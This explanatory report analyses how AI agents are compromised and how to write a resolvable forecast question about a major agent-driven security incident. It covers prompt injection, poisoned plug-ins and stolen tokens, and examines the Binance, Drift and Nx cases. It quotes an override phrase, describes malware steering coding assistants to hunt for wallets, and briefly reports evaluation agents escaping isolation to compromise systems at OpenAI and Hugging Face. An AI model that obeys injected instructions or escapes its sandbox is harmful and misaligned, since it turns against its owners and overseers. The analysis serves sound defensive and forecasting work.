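# Forecasting the first major security incident from autonomous AI agents

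## What AI agents are and how they are compromised

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction at each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases. Agents need access to other systems to do this work, and that access makes them worth attacking. A compromised agent is an agent, or an AI tool with access to other systems, that an outsider has turned against its owner or users.

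Researchers have compromised agents many times in demonstrations. A forecaster has to estimate how likely someone is to compromise one and cause major harm, when that might happen, and whether the victim, a government or the lead investigator will say publicly that an agent was involved. Those estimates depend on how agents work.

### What goes into an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that predicts how a given text continues. A model by itself produces only text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion over which actions to take.

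An agent might handle refunds for an online shop. Its developer writes standing instructions to be polite, check the order and refund up to a certain sum. When a customer's email arrives, the scaffolding puts the instructions, the email and a list of available tools into the model's context, which is all the text the model can process at that moment. The model then outputs a request to use a tool, perhaps to look up the order. The scaffolding carries out the lookup and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This time it may output a request to issue the refund. The loop continues until the model produces a final reply, and no person has to approve any step.

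Many agents also have a memory, notes that the software saves from one session and adds to the context of a later one. A false note can therefore steer an agent's work long after somebody planted it. An agent that acts on other systems usually needs credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove it is authorized. Agent tooling means these credentials and the connectors, plug-ins, skills and coding assistants that surround the model.

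How much harm an agent can cause depends mostly on its credentials. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies of the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Organisations tend to grant agents too many privileges. For example, the guidance describes a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. When agents pass work to one another, the risk from excess privileges spreads between them, because an attacker who controls one agent can influence any other that accepts whatever it sends.

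Incidents involving agents are also harder to reconstruct. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident with an ordinary AI system may involve only a single input and output, whereas one with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. Investigators need a record of that sequence to determine what went wrong. Without one, a compromise may never be publicly attributed, and a forecast that depends on attribution will miss it.

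### Why an agent cannot reliably tell orders from reading matter

In the refund example, the model received the developer's rules and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Nothing in that sequence separates instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older one. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never execute the data. The same fix can't be applied to a language model, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far.

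As partial remedies, developers label each piece of text with its source and train models to rank the owner's instructions above anything from a web page. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity and found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

Even perfect labels might not be enough. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, only a claim that the agent often cannot check. The agent will refuse legitimate refunds if it ignores all such claims and pay fraudulent ones if it accepts them. The paper generalizes this into an informal argument that no fixed rule can block every such attack without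 also blocking some honest requests, because an attacker can always invent a context that, if true, would make the forbidden action the right one.

They supported the argument by testing existing filters. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by a single clause, with one claiming that the assistant already had authorisation to act and the other making a neutral request. Two filters from Meta that look for injected instructions scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The score is the chance that a filter rates a random email claiming authorisation as more suspect than a random neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5.

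The test shows that filters trained to spot phrases like "ignore all instructions" miss attacks without such phrases, but it doesn't show that no filter could work. The impossibility argument is also limited, because it applies only to an agent that cannot verify what it reads. An agent with access to the real record of approvals could check it. Still, nobody can connect an agent to a reliable record of everything, and human clerks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares agents to customer support staff. A company expects that customers will sometimes fool its staff, so it caps the refunds that each of them can give. On this view, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, so the defender can limit that capability even if the attacker manages to influence the agent.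 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, goes further and recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every security rule outside it.

Forecasters can probably assume that some attacks will keep succeeding. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The damage from a successful attack depends mainly on what the agent can access.

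### Four routes to compromise

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview. The applicant does not need access to the recruiter's computers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens the method to phishing and warns that a broad instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for use against agents. This is evidence of intent, but it gives little indication of how much they have stolen.

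An attacker can also corrupt the tools an agent uses. The Australian guidance describes a firm that connects its support-ticket agent to another company's scheduling plug-in without checking what the plug-in may do. An attacker who takes over the plug-in can then reach account data, billing and refunds. If a thousand firms use the same plug-in, the attacker may reach all of them. This is a software supply chain attack, which reaches many victims by corrupting software or a service they all rely on. Agents add a complication because some load new packages mid-task, and they tend to select tools with persuasive descriptions.

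An attacker who steals an access token does not need to deceive the model. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of identity, so anyone who holds it can gain access. When an office worker connects an AI assistant to her mailbox, the assistant's maker may store a token for that mailbox, and a thief who copies the token can read her mail. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that organisations make such theft easier by leaving tokens unchanged for long periods or sharing one among several agents. A thief who acts under an agent's identity also leaves records that look like the agent's normal work.

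Cases of stolen access can be hard to classify. In April 2026 hackers used Context AI, a third-party AI tool, to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a web hosting company, and exposed credentials there. OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in an incident database with AI-generated summaries, lists the event as an AI incident because the hackers got in through the tool. A sceptic could call it an ordinary theft of access that happened to pass through an AI company, and the facts in the entry fit both descriptions.

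In the last route, an attacker already controls an employee's computer. For example, a bookkeeper opens an infected attachment, and the intruder finds her invoice assistant signed in. The intruder's instructions now come from the right account on the right machine, so the assistant has little reason to refuse them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from an authenticated user, and that whether this counts as a security incident depends on the threat model, meaning the defender's assumptions about who might attack and how. The question matters now because, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Binance's own account of the $6.3 billion theft from its cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026 includes both a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool.

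Only prompt injection exploits something peculiar to language models; the other routes predate agents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly chose phishing, credential theft and supply chain compromise over sophisticated attacks on a model, but those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had given agents access to much worth stealing. Opinion has since shifted. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's notice that agents bring novel threats, and equally wide agreement that established security principles still apply once adapted.

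Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, told the news site Axios that hacks of agents will become the "No. 1 attack vector". He has a commercial interest in the prediction, but Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* also gives a figure that lends it some support. Attacks on identity, meaning the misuse of accounts and credentials, made up 60% of the cases that Cisco's incident responders handled in 2024, and agents hold more and more of these credentials.

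### Victim, instrument, or no attacker at all

News reports use phrases like "AI agent attack" for three different kinds of event. In one, which includes all the routes above, an outsider turns the agent against the people it works for.

In other cases, the attacker uses the agent as a tool. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice breached 14 companies with the help of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agents were working for the novice and had not been hijacked.

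Sometimes an agent does harm without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's stored settings instead and leaked live passwords. In a much more serious case, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with some safeguards reduced, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Security researchers often trace such behaviour to specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. For instance, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart.

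NIST made similar distinctions. In its notice, it asked about attacks on models through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still poses a threat. It said it was not seeking comments on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

The forecast concerns incidents in which the agent is the victim. The other two kinds of event are useful evidence. The novice's 14 breaches suggest how much work an agent will do for whoever directs it, which helps in estimating what a hijacker could make one do. The Hugging Face case shows what an agent's abilities and access allow even when no outsider is trying to exploit them. But a forecaster who counts either as a past compromise will overstate how often compromises happen.

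Some events are borderline. If a criminal used his own agent to hijack a company's agent, that would count, because the company's agent ends up working against the company. In an example from the Australian guidance, an employee persuades an update agent to delete the firewall logs. That falls outside the definition because the employee is an insider.

### Three forecasting terms

A base rate is how often comparable events have happened in a given period. Four events in eight years give a base rate of one every two years, but the rate depends heavily on which past events the forecaster counts as comparable.

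The hazard rate is the expected number of qualifying events per year at a given time. Unlike an average over past years, it can rise from month to month as companies deploy more agents and give them more access.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. If a thief copies a token from an AI tool and uses it to empty an account, the theft counts under some criteria but not under those that require the model to have taken part.

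## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Two forecasters can agree that the "first major incident" is likely by 2028 and still expect different events. One may be thinking of a $200 million theft that began with a hijacked coding assistant, and the other of an agent that shuts down a hospital. Before they can compare probabilities, they have to agree on how much harm counts as major, what the agent must have done, who has to confirm it, and how long to wait for confirmation.

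### How much harm is enough

A large company can survive a loss of $100 million, but more events will cross a threshold at that level, so forecasters will find out sooner whether their methods work. A threshold of $1 billion is closer to what most people would call major, and it matches the figure in *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models. A threshold of $100 billion or 50 deaths is for catastrophes. The Binance theft would have to be about sixteen times larger to reach it.

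The death and dollar limits in that last threshold are badly matched. It treats 50 deaths as equal to $100 billion, or $2 billion a death. California's law pairs $1 billion with death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or about $20 million a person. An agent that disabled hospital equipment could kill 50 people while doing little damage in dollars. Most of the probability of reaching this threshold may therefore come from deaths, and a forecaster should estimate the probability of 50 deaths separately.

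A question about money lost must also specify whether to count gross or net losses. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the exchange said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. But an exchange can refill accounts from its own reserves without recovering the stolen coins.

Share prices cause a similar problem. A company might spend $80 million cleaning up after a breach and lose $3 billion in market value in the same week. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, written shortly before the bill passed, notes that a fall in equity value does not count as damage to property.

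A supply chain attack that costs a thousand firms $1 million each is a $1 billion incident only if the question counts it as one incident. Adding the losses together makes sense when the same attackers used the same compromise against every firm, but not for OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026), a single database entry that covers data breaches, deepfake scams, credit card theft and account hijacking.

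### What the agent must have done

Suppose attackers hijack an AI assistant at a payments company. The assistant searches old messages, finds an administrator's password and sends it to the attackers, one of whom logs in and transfers $1 billion. The theft counts under the broad reading, which requires only that a compromised agent or AI tool played a part in the attack. It doesn't count under the strict reading, because the compromised agent must itself have taken the decisive harmful action, and here a person moved the money. If the assistant had made the transfer itself, the theft would count under both readings.

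Large attacks involve many steps, which makes the broad reading much easier to satisfy. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's list of five techniques: fake recruitment interviews, malicious downloads, "compromised internal AI tooling", the compromise of employees' devices and an advanced method of authorising transactions. One of the five concerns an AI tool, and the list does not indicate how much it mattered.

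The broad reading needs a limit, or it will include attacks in which an AI product was only incidental. Binance traced the breach to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. If the download was ordinary malware disguised as the tool, the attackers had not yet used any AI system against its owner, and that step should not count.

The strict reading is also unclear in some cases. A hijacker may give an agent one instruction and leave it to work, or may dictate every command. It seems best to count both if the agent made the harmful tool call. Investigators can check who made a call more easily than judge how independent the agent was, and Pustozerova and colleagues list documenting autonomy among the unsolved problems of incident reporting.

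### How two laws define similar events

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment".

The definition sets no minimum sum. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), damage to property is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Just over €500 of damage might qualify if it ruined a machine that cost €10,000, although assessors should also consider the scale of the harm. The word "irreversible" makes part of the definition harder to meet. An attack that blacked out a region for a week would fail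 that part if engineers could restore everything, but one that permanently destroyed patient records could meet it.

The EU's causal test is close to the broad reading. Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. In one example, an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. The misreading still counts as a cause, despite the doctor's decision. However, the draft limits indirect causation to systems in their intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is unclear whether a hijacking would qualify.

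A forecasting question should probably not use this test, because somebody would have to establish what the attackers would have achieved without the agent, and victims rarely publish that kind of analysis. It is simpler to ask whether the attackers used the agent as a step in the attack, because a victim's statement can settle that.

California's definition is narrower. The State of California defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also do one of three things:

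- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

A "critical safety incident" includes any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The remaining case is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of money alone by a hijacked agent would normally count only if it met every part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

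The law's phrase "materially contribute" resembles the broad reading, but its phrase about oversight resembles the strict one. The law does not make clear whether a hijacker directing an agent counts as human oversight. For example, an article listed in the AI Incident Database describes a spying campaign, discovered by Anthropic in September 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's coding agent for up to 90% of the work and intervened at perhaps four to six decision points. Lawyers could argue either way about whether those interventions were meaningful oversight.

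Both definitions are current. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 3 in July, but only to change the definition of a safety component and add two categories of company size. The guidance on serious incidents was still a draft in August, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that California's bill became law on 29 September 2025. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. A question that relies on either law should quote its wording, so that an amendment cannot change the question while it is open.

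### Who has to confirm it

Public attribution means that the victim, a government or the lead investigator has stated that an AI agent was involved and how. The online ledger *AI Hacking Incidents*, which tracks attackers' use of AI, applies a similar standard for its highest grade, "confirmed". It also accepts statements from the company that provides the model. The statement needs supporting evidence, such as recovered prompts or the provider's usage records. When a security firm only infers that AI was involved, for example because the attackers' code looks machine-written, the ledger grades the case "strong". It grades cases with thin or second-hand evidence "suspected".

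Relying on a model provider alone is risky because it has a commercial interest in how people see its product, and outsiders usually cannot check its records. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 spying campaign, outside researchers were more measured than the company about the campaign's significance.

A strict standard of evidence will exclude some real cases. In May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, researchers linked a flood of malicious packages on the software registry RubyGems to OpenAI agents. RubyGems removed over 500 packages and suspended new registrations for four days. OpenAI confirmed use of the platform but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages. If the evidence for a hijacking were equally uncertain, the question would resolve to "no" even if the attribution was correct and the losses exceeded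 $1 billion.

The statement does not have to identify the attackers. Binance blamed North Korean hackers and North Korea denied responsibility, but that dispute has no bearing on what part the AI tools played.

### How long to wait

A question needs one deadline for the harm and a later one for the attribution. If both fall on 31 December 2027 and attribution always takes three months, no incident after September will count. That excludes a quarter of the year's incidents if they occur at a steady rate.

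Known cases give some idea of the delay before an incident is made public. Binance published its account about a week after the theft and about five months after the intrusion began. Anthropic took about two months from discovery to publication. These cases probably understate the usual delay, because both were made public. Allowing a year seems reasonable. A longer allowance would catch a few more incidents, but forecasters would have to wait longer to learn whether they were right.

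### What never becomes public

An incident reaches the public record only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an agent and decides to publish. Tracing depends on a log of the agent's steps, which may not exist. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, want that log to include the identity under which the agent made each tool call. Some evidence is short-lived, because manipulated text may be in the agent's context only while the agent runs.

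EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify that they must cover tool calls or changes to memory. If an attacker plants false notes gradually, the logs may expire before anyone notices the compromise. A compromised agent may also alter the logs.

Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing trade secrets in a full report can lead to under-reporting. They also consider an attacker who causes an incident just to force the victim to disclose them. EU aviation rules offer a partial remedy by combining a duty to report with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of those who report.

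A report to a regulator may not become public either. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. In the EU, the duty to report depends on harm, so a hijacking that does no serious damage need not be reported.

A company would struggle to hide a $1 billion loss, but it can leave out an AI tool's role in it. A question is therefore less likely to resolve "yes" than the event is to happen. In a hypothetical example, if there is a 30% chance of a qualifying incident and a 60% chance that someone then publicly attributes it to AI in time, the chance of a "yes" is 18%.

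### Why incident counts are not attack counts

On 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* held 289 entries: 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the total for 2025. The ledger grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 entries cite two or more independent publishers, 201 cite one, and the other 31 are known only through an incident database.

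The ledger covers attackers who use AI, and most of its cases do not involve compromised agents. Its early entries include cloned voices and faked video calls. In 197 cases, the AI only assisted a human. The share of entries in which AI carried out part of the attack itself has risen from none of 27 for 2024 to 13 of 80 for 2025 and 79 of 177 for 2026.

Each entry is an operation that somebody publicly reported. More entries could mean more attacks, but they could also mean that companies are looking harder for AI or that journalists are more interested in it. The ledger includes the same caution that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up.

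The ledger seems to miss many cases, judging by one company's records. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of Anthropic's investigations into malicious users. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) puts the number of banned accounts at 832 between March 2025 and March 2026, almost three times the ledger's total for all companies since 2023. Counting accounts is different from counting attacks, and one attacker may open several accounts, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

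Other databases have very different totals because they use different inclusion rules. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* lists more than 7,000 entries. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* tracks media coverage automatically, and one of its entries, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, is labeled "AI incident" although its summary names no victim. Forecasters can use such lists to find candidate cases, but a doubling of entries does not necessarily mean that attacks have doubled.

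### Two model questions

On the broad reading, the question could be:

> Will a single security incident in 2027, in which the attackers used a compromised AI agent or AI tool as a step in the attack, cause gross direct losses of at least $1 billion? The question resolves yes only if the victim, a national government or the lead investigator has said so publicly by 31 December 2028.

On the strict reading, it becomes:

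> Will a single security incident in 2027 cause at least $1 billion in gross direct losses, most of them caused by an action that a compromised AI agent itself took? The question resolves yes only if the victim, a national government or the lead investigator has said so publicly by 31 December 2028.

Both questions need the same supporting rules:

- The date of an incident is the day on which the losses began.
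- Gross direct losses are stolen or destroyed money and property, ransoms and the cost of restoring systems, at their value on the day and before any recovery or insurance. Falls in share prices do not count.
- Losses to several victims count together if the same attackers used the same compromise.
- An agent or tool is compromised if an outsider turned it against its owner or users. AI that the attackers ran themselves, accidents without an attacker and malware that only poses as an AI product do not count.
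- Using credentials stolen from an AI tool counts as a step on the broad reading. It is not an action by the agent on the strict one.
- The public statement must name the incident and describe what the agent or tool did. If statements conflict, the lead investigator's latest one before the deadline decides.

Neither question uses the word "first", because settling it would then also require deciding whether an earlier event had qualified. A forecaster can move both dates back to ask whether the event has already happened. They can also change the threshold to $100 million, or to $100 billion or 50 deaths, without changing the other rules.

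A small change of wording can reverse the answer. In the payments company example, the assistant found a password and a thief used it to move the money. The answer to the strict question is "no" because the assistant did not take the action that caused the loss, but it would be "yes" if the question said "enabled" instead of "took".

The word "gross" is just as important. If the question's dates were moved back to cover October 2026, Binance's loss of $6.34 billion would easily pass the $1 billion threshold. But if the question said "net" instead, and the replenished 98% counted as recovered, the loss would be only about $127 million and the answer would be "no", regardless of what the AI tools did.

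## Whether the incidents of 2025 and 2026 already count

Both model questions are about 2027. If we move them back a year to cover losses that began in 2026, the deadline for someone to say publicly what the AI did is 31 December 2027, so any verdict on this year's cases is provisional. For cases from 2025, the deadline is 31 December 2026, which leaves a few weeks for new evidence. Among the leading candidates, only the Binance theft has documented losses above $1 billion.

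### How the Binance theft unfolded

The attackers targeted Binance for about five months before they took anything. In June, an engineer on the team that maintains the exchange's wallets was looking for an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software (Landymore, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, 2026). Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

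In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company contacted him on a genuine recruitment platform. According to Constantin, the interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer at the interviewers' request. The assignment contained malware that replaced one of his development tools with a version that could take commands from the attackers. Binance's defences on the device did not detect it.

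On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to get into the devices of two wallet developers. EconoTimes reported that one device held a token with permission to deploy containers, which are self-contained packages of software that run on a company's servers.

Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises wallet transactions. Between 4:05 and 4:09 p.m. New York time on 29 October, they moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five hot (internet-connected) wallets. They also took about 970,500 Solana, 44.2 million Optimism and 18,270 bitcoin. None of these transfers went through the exchange's usual withdrawal process.

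The first public account, Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted early on 30 October, mentioned a compromised engineer's laptop and a service container but not the AI tool. The exchange first mentioned AI on 3 November, in a preliminary report on its investigation. Anyone who settled the broad question before then would have answered "no".

### The size of the loss

Binance's figure of $6.34 billion is preliminary and may change with reconciliation and market prices. Outsiders can check it more easily than most corporate losses because cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Other firms published different estimates, but the theft would fall below the $1 billion threshold only if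 Binance's figure were more than six times too high.

The theft also passes on most net measures. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, slightly less than the $3 billion the exchange had announced on 30 October. Even if Binance recovers all of that, about $3.5 billion would still be missing. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that by 13 November the exchange had replaced all the affected tokens with its own funds, and that Binance says no users lost money. Binance therefore bore the loss itself, and the net figure of $127 million in the previous section would count the company's own money as a recovery.

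### Who has said what about the attack

Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that on the weekend after the Binance theft, the FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, their name for a North Korean hacking campaign. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, quotes the FBI's statement that North Korea was responsible, which North Korea denies.

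Only Binance has provided evidence of the AI's part in the attack, which the model questions require. A victim's statement is enough under the resolution criteria, but a second source would be better, since Binance is describing its own security failure and a long, sophisticated campaign is less embarrassing than a careless one. But Binance had little to gain by volunteering that attackers had misused one of its own tools, so that detail is more believable.

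Greig also describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions in the days after the theft, as the thieves swapped the coins to hide their origin. Ordinary scripts can make such transactions, and any AI agent involved would have been the thieves' own, so it would not count.

### What is not public about the AI tool

Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the tool was an agent. Binance has called it "internal AI tooling" and said attackers used it to reach two more devices. That description could fit several quite different events.

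The tool might have been an assistant that answers questions from company documents, in which case the attackers could have asked it who maintained the signing service and how those people's machines were set up, then broken in by other means. Or it might have been a coding agent able to run commands on colleagues' systems, which the attackers could have instructed from a trusted account. The attackers may also have taken credentials stored by the tool without using the model at all.

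The second and third possibilities would fairly clearly satisfy the broad reading. The first is harder to fit because a compromised AI tool must have access to other systems to count, and a search assistant can only read from them. Binance described the tooling as compromised, and EconoTimes reports that Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools after the attack. The rebuilding is weak evidence of compromise, because a company that has just lost $6 billion will probably rebuild anything the intruders may have touched.

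Logs could settle this if Binance's tool had its own identity, because investigators could then tell its actions apart from those of the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled. If the tool acted under his account, they may never be able to distinguish the two. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that two weeks before the theft, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, had recommended giving deployed agents separate identities and logging their consequential actions.

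It is also unclear whether the theft would have succeeded without the tool. The attackers already controlled a work computer and had known since June who was on the wallet team. They could have sent the team malicious files, as they had done to one of the team's colleagues. But they got into that computer in September and reached the wallet developers only on 20 October, with the tool's help. Perhaps the tool gave them something they had failed to get in other ways, or perhaps they were being careful.

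Nguyen Le Thanh, founder of the security company Verichains, told Tuoi Tre News that intruders used to take weeks to move between systems and can now do it in hours or minutes with AI. He was speaking of attackers in general, and Binance has hired his company, so his comment is not evidence about what happened in October.

An independent review may help, but it won't necessarily resolve the uncertainty. Binance has chosen Verichains, SlowMist (a blockchain security company) and Mandiant (Google's incident response company) to carry it out, and had not disclosed any results by 26 November. The stated purpose is to assess the exchange's existing infrastructure and find vulnerabilities, which the three companies could do thoroughly without publishing anything about what the AI tool did on 20 October.

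### Whether Binance should count

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes the best-known argument about the AI tool's importance in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he said that "none of it required a model."

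People can use the Binance theft to argue for either side. A sceptic will point out that nearly the whole attack would have been possible ten years ago. The hackers specialise in stealing cryptocurrency and would presumably have gone after Binance whether or not Binance used AI. If forecasters treat the theft as the first major agent incident, they may end up predicting how often North Korea robs exchanges rather than the risk from AI agents. The sceptic can add that, as Makhana Mornings points out, Binance has not shown that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

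But Segal also thinks the tool matters. He says this is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. With the tool's help, the attackers went from the infected computer to the wallet developers' devices, where they found the deployment token. Nine days later they reached the signing service. Most big attacks will probably look like this, with AI involved in only one or two of many steps. A definition that excluded all mixed attacks would exclude most of the cases a forecaster needs to anticipate.

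This dispute doesn't affect the broad question, which is only whether the attackers used a compromised AI tool as a step. The victim says they did, so the answer today would be "yes". A reasonable estimate is a 90% chance that the answer will be the same at the deadline. The remaining 10% is mostly the chance that investigators find the tool contributed nothing or had no real access to other systems.

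On the strict reading, the answer is no. The losses came from a script that the attackers ran with stolen credentials, nine days after they used the AI tool. The answer would change only if investigators found that a compromised agent had itself made the transfers. Nothing published so far suggests this, and the chance of such a finding seems to be 2% or 3%.

Some news coverage overstates the AI's role. Constantin's article opens by saying that the hackers used an internal AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but according to details later in the article, they used the tool at an earlier stage. Landymore's headline blames "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language requests). The engineer in June was looking for an AI product, but he installed a corrupted package manager, a step that does not count under either reading.

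### Two attacks from August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave Drift access to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales and support records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from those accounts. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and access keys. Google said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

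Several victims were security companies, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Mandiant's investigation, which Salesloft later published, found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens they used to steal the data.

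Drift mattered to the attackers because it held access tokens for hundreds of other companies, and the model behind it played no part in the attack. The theft of those tokens meets the causal test on the broad reading but not on the strict one.

Its size is harder to judge. Seven hundred victims would have to lose an average of about $1.4 million each to reach $1 billion, which is very unlikely because most of them had records copied and had to replace some keys. To reach $100 million, they would need to lose an average of only about $143,000 each. A large company could spend that much on cleaning up, but much of the cost would be investigation and staff time, which the definition of direct losses may not cover. Nobody has published a total, so the answer at the lower threshold is "no" for lack of evidence, and it could be wrong.

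The other attack began on 26 August 2025, when someone published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. They were available for about five hours. The malware collected credentials from developers' computers and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. If a developer had an AI coding assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon installed, the malware also instructed the assistant to search the computer for cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files.

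GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the repositories. Attackers then used some of the stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. As with Drift, there is no published total for the losses.

Nx is in one way a better example of a compromised agent than Binance or Drift, because security researchers recovered the instructions and know what the assistants were told to do. The assistants ran on their owners' machines with their owners' permissions, but followed the attacker's instructions. However, ordinary code in the same malware collected many of the credentials, and the attack would have done serious damage even on computers without an assistant.

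### Attacks on agent tooling in 2026

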